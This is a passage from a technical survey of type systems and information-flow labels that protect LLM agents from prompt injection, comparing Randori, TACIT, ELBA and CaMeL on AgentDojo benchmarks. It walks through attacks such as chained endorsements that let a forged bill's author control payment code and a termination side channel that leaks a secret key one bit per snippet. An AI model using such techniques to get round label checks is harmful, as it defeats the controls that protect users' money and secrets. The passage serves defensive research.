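In Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, the planning model writes the endorsements into the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, so nothing in a bill can cause it to add one. If a model writes code after reading the bill, that code runs under {U}, and any `endorse` in it has no effect.

A chain of endorsements can get around this protection, as an invented program shows:

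```
let advice = endorse {} (quarantine ("What should I do about this bill? " + bill)) in
let act = (@("Write a function of the state that does this: " + advice)).[1] in
act state
```

The bill's author may control `advice`. Once the program endorses `advice`, the text enters the main conversation without raising the conversation's label. The function `act` then runs under {} and can use `endorse` as freely as the original plan could.

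To stop such chains, Garby and colleagues add a third mark, E, for data that a program has already endorsed. Generated code may no longer contain `endorse` and has to use a library function:

```
robust_endorse = λv.
    let _ = assert {U, S} v in
    endorse {E} v
```

The `assert` stops the program if `v` already has the mark E. An `if` would not work, because the result of a label test against {U, S} has that label itself, and the endorsement would run under it. In the example, `advice` now gets the label {E}, so the conversation and everything inside `act` get it too, and a second endorsement fails.

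This only partly limits the damage, because the function `act` can still pay an account number written into its own code. That constant has the label {E}, which a bank tool has to accept or it would again reject the honest bill's endorsed account number. The function blocks a second endorsement but cannot ensure that the first one is wise. Garby and colleagues have not formally defined what it guarantees.

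Garby and colleagues are also clear that neither the mark E nor a limit on bits determines *which* account number the agent should trust. In their view, the authority comes from the user, who agreed to trust the file's contents by asking the agent to pay the bill in it. The `endorse` in the plan only records that decision. This is a reasonable account of the December bill, where the request names the file. With a vaguer request, the planning model has to guess how far the user's trust extends, and the calculus doesn't check the guess. Nor, they acknowledge, does it prevent a model from endorsing every value, which would make the bank tool's check on recipients pointless. A reviewer can at least search a plan for the word `endorse`, whereas no such marker appears when CaMeL accidentally trusts text inserted into a string.

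*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a system whose planning model must choose a reason for each endorsement. It can accept a value that the user wrote in the task, or a website on a list approved by the operator. It can also have a model find the value again on an approved website, given only the value's purpose as stated in the task, and compare the two answers. An agent could use this last method to look up the electricity company's account number on the company's own site. That would catch a forged bill, which delegation alone cannot do, but only when a second source exists.

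### Randori's practice runs

An error message containing text from the bill would leave every later plan with the label {U}, so Randori lets the model practise on invented data first. In practice mode, `send_money` does nothing, and `read_file` returns the same placeholder text for every file. The resulting errors contain no outside data, so the conversation keeps the label {}. When the practice plan runs without errors, or the model has used up its attempts, the model writes a final version, which runs once on the real data.

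The tools do not raise label errors in practice mode, so if the model leaves out an endorsement, the error appears only in the final run and stops it.

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking suite, which has 16 tasks and 9 attacks. They ran each task, and each combination of task and attack, three times with each model. They also ran Randori with `endorse` removed, and CaMeL with its policies on and off. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the user's task, with 95% confidence intervals:

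| Agent | Model | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 ± 18.9 | 65.0 ± 6.7 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0 ± 20.0 | 63.4 ± 6.8 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 ± 22.0 | 59.5 ± 6.2 |
| Randori, no `endorse` | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5 ± 24.2 | 60.2 ± 7.2 |
| Randori, no `endorse` | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2 ± 23.3 | 56.2 ± 6.8 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 ± 23.4 | 71.1 ± 7.7 |
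| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 ± 21.4 | 72.2 ± 7.4 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 30.0 ± 8.1 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 ± 26.6 | 41.5 ± 7.9 |

Endorsement added six completed runs out of 48 with Qwen and five with MiMo. The intervals are far too wide to establish a gain of that size, but there is good reason to believe the gain is real, because three of the tasks require the agent to read a file and act on what it finds, and the label checks make those tasks impossible without `endorse`.

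Garby and colleagues conclude that Randori matches CaMeL without policies and completes about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with them. The first claim is weak because, with only 16 tasks and intervals of about 20 points either way, the evaluation could miss a considerable difference. The second is better supported. The intervals overlap in the runs without attacks but are clearly separate in the runs under attack. However, many of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish. The 71.1% for GPT-5.2, for example, comes from 135 of 432 planned runs. If the unfinished runs were harder or easier than the rest, the comparison is biased.

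The two agents also enforced different rules. Randori implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which Garby and colleagues say they simplified. In their list of tools, only `read_file` marks its result as untrusted, so the subject line of a past transaction apparently counts as trusted even if a stranger wrote it. The tool for scheduling a payment checks that the amount is trusted but doesn't check the recipient. These looser rules probably account for part of Randori's lead. With MiMo, Randori completed 54.2% of runs even without `endorse`, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with policies. A fair test of endorsement would give both agents the same policies.

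### The two attacks that worked

Across the three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The benchmark explains much of this low rate. A plan for the user's task could have carried out the attack in only 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, or 423 runs. Even in runs of this kind, attacks on CaMeL with its policies *off* succeeded in only 3 of 282. Because these attacks mostly fail without label checks, they are a poor test of whether the checks work. The sample is also so small that a system that resisted the attack in all 47 combinations would have a 95% interval for the share of attacks resisted with a lower bound of 92.4%.

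Both successful attacks came from the same combination, with GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Each combination ran three times per model, so this attack succeeded in two of three runs. An average over 1,296 runs understates how vulnerable such a request is.

Removing `endorse` blocks this attack but also blocks the honest payment. No label can separate the two cases, because the attacker's instructions and the honest ones come from the same file. Protection has to come from controlling who can write to that file, checking the account number against a second source, or showing the number to the user before sending the payment.

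## 2026: generated code checked by a general-purpose type system

LLMbda is a new language, so Garby and colleagues had to write its interpreter, libraries and proofs themselves. Other researchers have the agent write Scala or Haskell, which already have compilers, libraries and decades of research on their types. The harness compiles each program the model writes and runs it only if it passes the type check, so the model may write new code at any point in a task, even after reading an attacker's text.

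### Capabilities in types

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, which runs agent code written in Scala 3. In Scala, a capability is an ordinary object, such as a file handle, that gives its holder a right. Code without a handle for a file can't write to that file, and no code can forge a handle. In CaMeL, by contrast, "capabilities" are metadata on values.

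Scala 3 also has an experimental feature called *capture checking*, which records in a value's type which capabilities the value holds. If `f` is a file handle, the function

```
(s: String) => f.write(s)
```

has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. It takes a string, returns an empty value and may use `f`. The set in braces is the *capture set*. It may list a capability that the function never uses, but it can't omit one that it does use. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no set, is *pure*. It holds no capabilities, so it can't write, print or send anything. A pure function can stand in wherever the program expects one that may use `f`, but not the other way round.

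TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper:

```
trait Classified[+T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The agent can compute with the contents only by passing a function to `map`, which wraps the result again. The plain arrow in the type of `op` means that this function must be pure. The Dependency Core Calculus of 1999 has a similar wrapper for each label, but it has no files or networks, so its rules only have to restrict what a computation returns. Scala programs can use both, so Scala also has to restrict what a computation does while it runs.

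### One program that compiles and one that does not

Suppose the December bill is for 80 euros and the user's balance is in a file that the user has marked as classified. This program works out the note and saves it in another classified file:

```
requestFileSystem("/bank") {
  val balance = readClassified("/bank/balance.txt")
  val note = balance.map { b =>
    if b.trim.toInt < 160 then "large" else "normal" }
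  writeClassified("/bank/note.txt", note)
}
```

The function inside `map` uses only its argument and some constants. Its type is `String -> String`, so the compiler accepts it, and `note` has the type `Classified[String]`.

The next program tries to put the note in an ordinary file, which the agent could read afterwards:

```
requestFileSystem("/bank") {
  val balance = readClassified("/bank/balance.txt")
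  val out = access("/bank/outbox.txt")
  balance.map { b =>
    if b.trim.toInt < 160 then out.write("large")
    else out.write("normal") }
}
```

Now the function has the type `String ->{out} Unit`, but `map` requires a pure function. The compiler rejects the program because `out` cannot flow into an empty capture set. Odersky and colleagues show the same kind of error for a program from their tests that tried to write classified text to a file.

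The rejected program writes only fixed words, so it leaks the secret through an implicit flow. The compiler catches this without a program-counter label because it forbids every outside effect in code that can access the secret.

The function `requestFileSystem` also limits how long the agent can use the files. The block passed to it receives a capability for the directory `/bank`, and the type of the block's result cannot include that capability. The compiler therefore rejects a block that returns a function for reading the files later.

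If the balance file contains text that is not a number, `toInt` fails at run time. When an error occurs inside a classified computation, TACIT hides its details, including any text quoted in the error message. When the agent prints `note`, the user's terminal shows "large", but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. A second, trusted model, which can run on the user's own machine, may process classified text, and its answer stays classified. The company that hosts the planning model therefore never receives the balance.

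### What the type check assumes

Full Scala has type casts and reflection, which can prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. TACIT forbids both in agent code by compiling it in a restricted *safe mode*. *Capturing Types* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Odersky and colleagues, 2023) developed a calculus for capture checking, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) gives a type-safety proof, checked in Lean 4, for an extended version of it. These proofs cover only small calculi, and Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet proved that safe mode ensures purity as intended.

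The implementation has also lagged behind the design. According to the README of *TACIT*, the code published by lampepfl, the developers were using a validator that searches for forbidden text patterns to enforce safe mode, and planned to switch to the compiler's own version. A list of patterns is much weaker than a type system because it catches only the tricks its developers thought of.

TACIT does not cover timing or termination. Odersky and colleagues describe the danger as an agent leaking a single bit by taking more or less time over classified data. But an agent can submit one snippet after another:

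```
key.map { k => if bit(k, 17) then loop() else () }
```

Here `bit` and `loop` are small functions that the agent writes. If the snippet hangs, bit 17 of the key is 1. Leaking a 120-bit key takes 120 such snippets. The threat model includes a malicious planning model, which could write these snippets, so a deployment would need to limit both running time and the number of attempts.

The types also do little about untrusted data that is not secret. If the bill is an ordinary file, the model reads it and might then write a program that sends a payment to a thief's account. The compiler accepts this program if the agent has the right to make payments, because the thief's account number is a string like any other. Marking the bill as classified keeps its text away from the planning model, but it also keeps the legitimate account number inside the wrapper.

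### TACIT's tests

Odersky and colleagues built a test in which an agent works on a software project that contains a directory of secrets. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 on 120 combinations of a user task and an injected instruction, plus 11 requests in which the user asks for the secrets outright or under a pretext. With classified types, neither model leaked a secret in any of its 131 runs. Without them, Sonnet leaked in two runs and MiniMax in eleven, eight of them when the user asked for the secrets. With the types, Sonnet still completed 99.2% of its user tasks and MiniMax 90.0%.

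The results on AgentDojo are less clear. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with CaMeL's figures taken from its own paper:

| Model | System | Banking | Office | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

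With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four settings and trailed by nearly 30 percentage points in the office setting. TACIT's only large lead was in travel with Gemini, where CaMeL almost always failed. Odersky and colleagues still call the two systems comparable.

One attack succeeded against TACIT in 1,926 runs, through quoted hotel reviews, as in CaMeL's tests. This result is weak evidence about the types, because emails, files and bank transactions reached the program as classified data in these tests. The planning model therefore never saw most of the injected text, and Willison's two-model pattern gives the same protection.

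It is also unclear how strictly this version enforced purity. The listed signature of `sendMoney` includes no capability. According to the prompt, side effects inside `map` run immediately, and the model should "put commits in exactly the place where you want them to happen". This suggests that a program could call `sendMoney` inside `map` with an account number that an auxiliary model had read from the bill. If so, the agent could pay honest bills, but the types did not protect the choice of recipient.

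Writing Scala did not substantially hurt agents on ordinary tasks. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with typed programs than with ordinary tool calls. On a software-repair benchmark, one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

### A function that asks for code

TACIT's type system checks the agent's programs but not the loop that calls the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, and Zhou and colleagues, in their work on language-based agent control, bring the loop inside the language by making the model an ordinary function. LACUNA uses Scala. Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA (formerly TypeGuard), uses Haskell, where the function is

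```
agent :: Defs -> Prompt -> t
```

`Defs` lists the types and functions that the generated code may use. The result type `t` comes from the place where the program calls `agent`. If the surrounding code needs a date, the model must write a program that produces one. ELBA sends the model the prompt, the definitions and the expected type, then checks the reply. If the check fails, the model receives the compiler's error and tries again. If the check succeeds, the reply runs in place of the call.

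Haskell's types already separate pure computation from effects. A program of type `Int` can only compute a number, but one that also reads files or uses the network has the type `IO Int`. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a public calculator calls `agent` with the result type `Int`, and a user asks it to delete every file on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. If the model writes a program that does both, the type checker rejects it.

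### Provenance by a hidden constructor

Most useful agents need some effects. A developer can allow a few of them by defining a new effect type with its own operations. Zhou and colleagues do this for an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. In outline, the operations are:

```
dblpSearch      :: String -> BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Bib)
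appendToBibFile :: Trusted Bib -> BibIO ()
```

`Trusted` is a wrapper whose constructor, the function that creates its values, is visible only inside the library. The agent can read, compare and sort trusted entries, but it can get them only from `dblpFetchBib`. An invented entry is a plain `Bib`, which `appendToBibFile` doesn't accept. Haskell's usual function for writing files returns an `IO` action, so the agent can't use it in a program of type `BibIO ()`. The type `Trusted Bib` itself records that an entry came from DBLP, so the wrapper doesn't store a provenance label.

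A bank could protect payments in the same way, with one function that fetches a `Trusted` account number from the user's address book and a payment function that accepts only `Trusted` account numbers. Code that tried to pay a thief's account number taken from a bill would then fail the type check. But text in the bill could still lead the model to pay the wrong person in the address book. The types restrict where the account number comes from, but they don't track the implicit flow from the bill to the choice among trusted numbers.

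Generated code can also call `agent`, which lets a model look at a search result before deciding what to do next. If the call is inside a `BibIO` program, the new code must also have a `BibIO` type. The parent's restrictions therefore also apply to the sub-agent. The parent can give it a stricter type, such as `Int`, but can't give it the type `IO ()`, because the compiler would reject the parent's own code.

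### LIO with a model inside

Zhou and colleagues handle both secrecy and trust by reusing LIO, a 2011 Haskell library that keeps one label for everything a program has read and raises it as needed. The generated program must have LIO's effect type, so it can reach the outside world only through LIO's operations, which check labels at run time.

Calling `agent` inside a `toLabeled` block gives an improved version of Willison's two-model pattern. Unlike his quarantined model, a sub-agent in ELBA keeps its tools after reading the bill, and LIO blocks only the calls that the sub-agent's current label forbids. For example, the sub-agent could look up the company's address on a public website, but could not make a payment that requires trusted data.

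### A theorem about any host language

Zhou and colleagues prove that adding `agent` to a language preserves whatever the language's types already guarantee. Let $L$ be the host language, and let $\text{traces}(e)$ be the set of traces that program $e$ can produce, where a trace is a sequence of tool calls with observable effects. A predicate $P$ on such sets is a *type system property* for the type $t$ if

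$$\vdash_L e : t \quad\text{implies}\quad P(\text{traces}(e)) \quad\text{for every program } e.$$

For `BibIO ()`, $P$ could require that every write in every trace contains an entry from DBLP.

The extended language, $L_{\text{agent}}$, adds a function $\text{agent}^n_t$ for each result type $t$ and each limit $n$ on how deeply agent calls may nest. An unknown function $\mathcal{O}_t$, the oracle, stands for the model. With $\kappa$ for the rest of the program's state, the rule for a successful call is

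$$\frac{\mathcal{O}_t(n, \text{defs}, \text{prompt}) = e' \qquad \Gamma_{\text{defs}} \vdash e' : t}{\langle \text{agent}^{n+1}_t\ \text{defs}\ \text{prompt},\ \kappa \rangle \to \langle \text{Some}(e'),\ \kappa \rangle}$$

The call returns `Nothing` if the generated program $e'$ fails the type check or the nesting limit is 0. The theorem is that every type system property of $L$ also holds for $L_{\text{agent}}$.

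The proof translates the agent back into the host language by defining a host function $a^n_t$ that imitates $\text{agent}^n_t$. At depth 0, $a^0_t$ returns `Nothing`. At depth $n+1$, $a^{n+1}_t$ queries the model, checks the reply, replaces each agent call in the reply with the matching host function for a smaller depth, and evaluates the result. Replacing every agent call in a program $e$ gives a host program $e_L$ with the same type as $e$ and, by induction on the depth, the same traces. Since $e_L$ is an ordinary host program, $P(\text{traces}(e_L))$ holds, so $P(\text{traces}(e))$ holds too.

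The proof is short because all the difficult parts are assumptions about the host language $L$. It assumes that $L$ already has a typed version of `eval`, a function that type-checks and runs a piece of syntax, so the host's guarantee must hold for programs that use this function. That is easy to believe for bibliographies, because generated code can use only the names in `Defs`, which don't include the hidden constructor. For LIO, Zhou and colleagues cite existing soundness proofs but don't show that those proofs cover a version with `eval`.

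The host language must also be sound in practice. Standard Haskell includes `unsafePerformIO`, a function that lets code with side effects have the type of a pure computation. ELBA's developers can compile agent code in Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language that excludes this function. Users still have to trust the compiler, the interpreter and the library behind the hidden constructor. LLMbda, by comparison, has a machine-checked proof about the interpreter that runs its programs.

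The oracle is deterministic, but real models sample their replies. This doesn't matter when every trace must satisfy a rule on its own, as with the bibliography, because whatever program the model returns has passed the type check. Properties that compare runs need more care, because two runs may differ only by chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest storing each reply and reusing it whenever the same prompt recurs, but an agent that asks twice for a fresh draft would then get the same one both times. Garby and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing probabilities.

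### Does the theorem cover noninterference?

Noninterference compares runs that start with different secrets, which is awkward under this definition of a trace. Reading a balance presumably has no observable effect, so it doesn't appear in a trace. Suppose one program sends "large" or "normal" depending on the balance, and another chooses between the same words based on a public setting. Both programs have the same two traces, one for each word, so no predicate on the set of traces can reject the first program and accept the second.

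The definition works if each trace also records what the run read:

$$(\text{balance } 100,\ \text{send "large"}) \qquad (\text{balance } 10{,}000,\ \text{send "normal"})$$

Noninterference then becomes a predicate on the set of traces. Any two traces with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, apart from runs that stop early. The proof should still hold, because replacing the agent calls does not change what a run reads or sends.

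A model that has read the balance can write a different program for each balance, but LIO's ordinary rules stop those programs from leaking it to a public channel. A program must call `unlabel` before it can put the balance into a prompt, and this raises the current label to {S}. The model's code then runs under {S}, so LIO blocks anything it tries to send to a public channel. If the current label is still {}, the prompt contains only public data, so two runs with different balances send the same prompt and, with a fixed oracle, get the same program. LLMbda has a special rule that runs each reply under the label of its conversation, while LIO achieves the same effect without a rule for models.

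So the theorem does seem to cover noninterference, if LIO guarantees it for programs with `eval`. The guarantee would cover what the agent's tools reveal. As with LLMbda, it would not cover what the company hosting the model learns from the prompts, or apply to a model that remembers earlier prompts.

### Checking before the run or during it

A static check normally happens before a program starts. Generated code can only be checked once the model returns it, which is after the agent has started but before that code runs. In 2009, Chugh and colleagues treated JavaScript code that arrives late as "holes" in a program. Here the expected type describes what may fill the hole.

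One advantage is that none of the code runs if the check fails. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model writes a snippet that subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns a sentence where the program expects a number. Scala's compiler rejects the whole snippet, so the balance stays at 100. Python would subtract the 50 before detecting the mistake. The compiler's error also carries no new data from the bill to the model, unlike a runtime error.

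LIO's checks happen too late for either advantage. This program passes the type check:

```
do content <- httpGet "http://phony.com/data"
   writeToUser content
```

The label error occurs on the second line, after the request has gone out. Whether LIO raises such an error may also depend on a secret, but ELBA retries only after type errors.

But a type checker can't make decisions that depend on facts known only at run time. An agent often learns who wrote a message only when it reads the message, and each sender may need a different label. LIO handles this by storing labels as values. TACIT's types only separate classified data from everything else, a distinction the developer can make in advance. ELBA's file-access library combines static and run-time checks. Its types require the agent to use a `Path` value instead of a string, and the library checks at run time that no symbolic link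 leads outside the permitted directory.

Type checking also makes it easier to support a full programming language. Odersky and colleagues say that CaMeL excludes user-defined functions, and argue that precisely analyzing how data flows through arbitrary functions can take exponential time. Capture sets avoid this analysis because each function's type lists the capabilities it holds and the compiler can check functions one at a time. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that capture checking took less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library.

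### ELBA and CaMeL on Slack tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. They also combined each task with five attacks, each worded in three ways, for 315 attacked runs per model. The first number in each cell is the number of tasks completed without an attack, and the second is the total under attack:

| Model | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | CaMeL, policies off |
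|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10, 153 | 5, 69 | 18, 264 | 15, 211 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9, 141 | 6, 89 | 16, 275 | 16, 242 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10, 148 | 5, 74 | 16, 243 | 17, 248 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8, 129 | 4, 71 | 14, 235 | 13, 169 |

With policies on, ELBA completed nearly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. The difference without attacks is uncertain because there were 21 tasks per model, and one of the 95% intervals runs from −7.4 to +34.1 percentage points. The results under attack are much clearer. ELBA likely did better because it can write new code after reading a message, while CaMeL has to plan the whole task first. This flexibility also makes ELBA slower, and it took about three times as long as CaMeL. Retries used only 3.4% of ELBA's time, so type errors were not the main cause of the slowdown.

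As in the comparison between Randori and CaMeL, the two systems enforced different policies. ELBA lowers an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the data it has just read. Zhou and colleagues designed this policy themselves and leave a comparison with standard policies to future work. CaMeL's strict mode, which tracks branches, gave almost the same results here as its normal mode.

No attack succeeded against either system, even with the policies turned off. These models ignored the planted instructions, so the ordinary benchmark could not show whether the policies work.

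### Forcing the injection to succeed

Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the model's resistance from the test. Whenever a sub-agent received data containing the marker that AgentDojo puts in front of an injected instruction, ELBA deleted the real task from the prompt and left only that data. The sub-agent then had nothing to follow but the attacker's instructions. Seven rounds of 105 combinations gave 735 runs for each configuration:

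| Model | Attacks resisted, policies on | Attacks resisted, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

Up to 42% of the attacks succeeded with policies off, and none succeeded with policies on. The benchmark had flagged 29 of the 2,940 protected runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a certain web address, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found no violation of their policies.

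This is better evidence for label checks than an ordinary AgentDojo score, because it shows what happens after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. But those instructions were fixed, and the attacker did not know the policies or try to write code that gets around them, for example by leaking a secret through repeated failures.

The protection was expensive. Depending on the model, completed tasks fell from 67–76% of runs to 40–48%.

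### Invented citations

Zhou and colleagues tested the bibliography agent without an attacker. They gave it 100 computer-science topics and counted a citation as false if its authors, year or DOI were wrong. None of its 925 citations was false, while an ordinary agent with the same model (Sonnet 5) and a web-search tool produced 19 false citations out of 1,002.

The agent scored zero because the hidden constructor allowed it only to copy entries from DBLP. But the two agents also used different data sources. The ordinary agent wrote its citations from search results and memory, and might have made fewer mistakes with a DBLP tool, even without types. The types also don't check whether a paper suits the topic, so an agent that filled every bibliography with genuine but irrelevant papers would have scored zero too.
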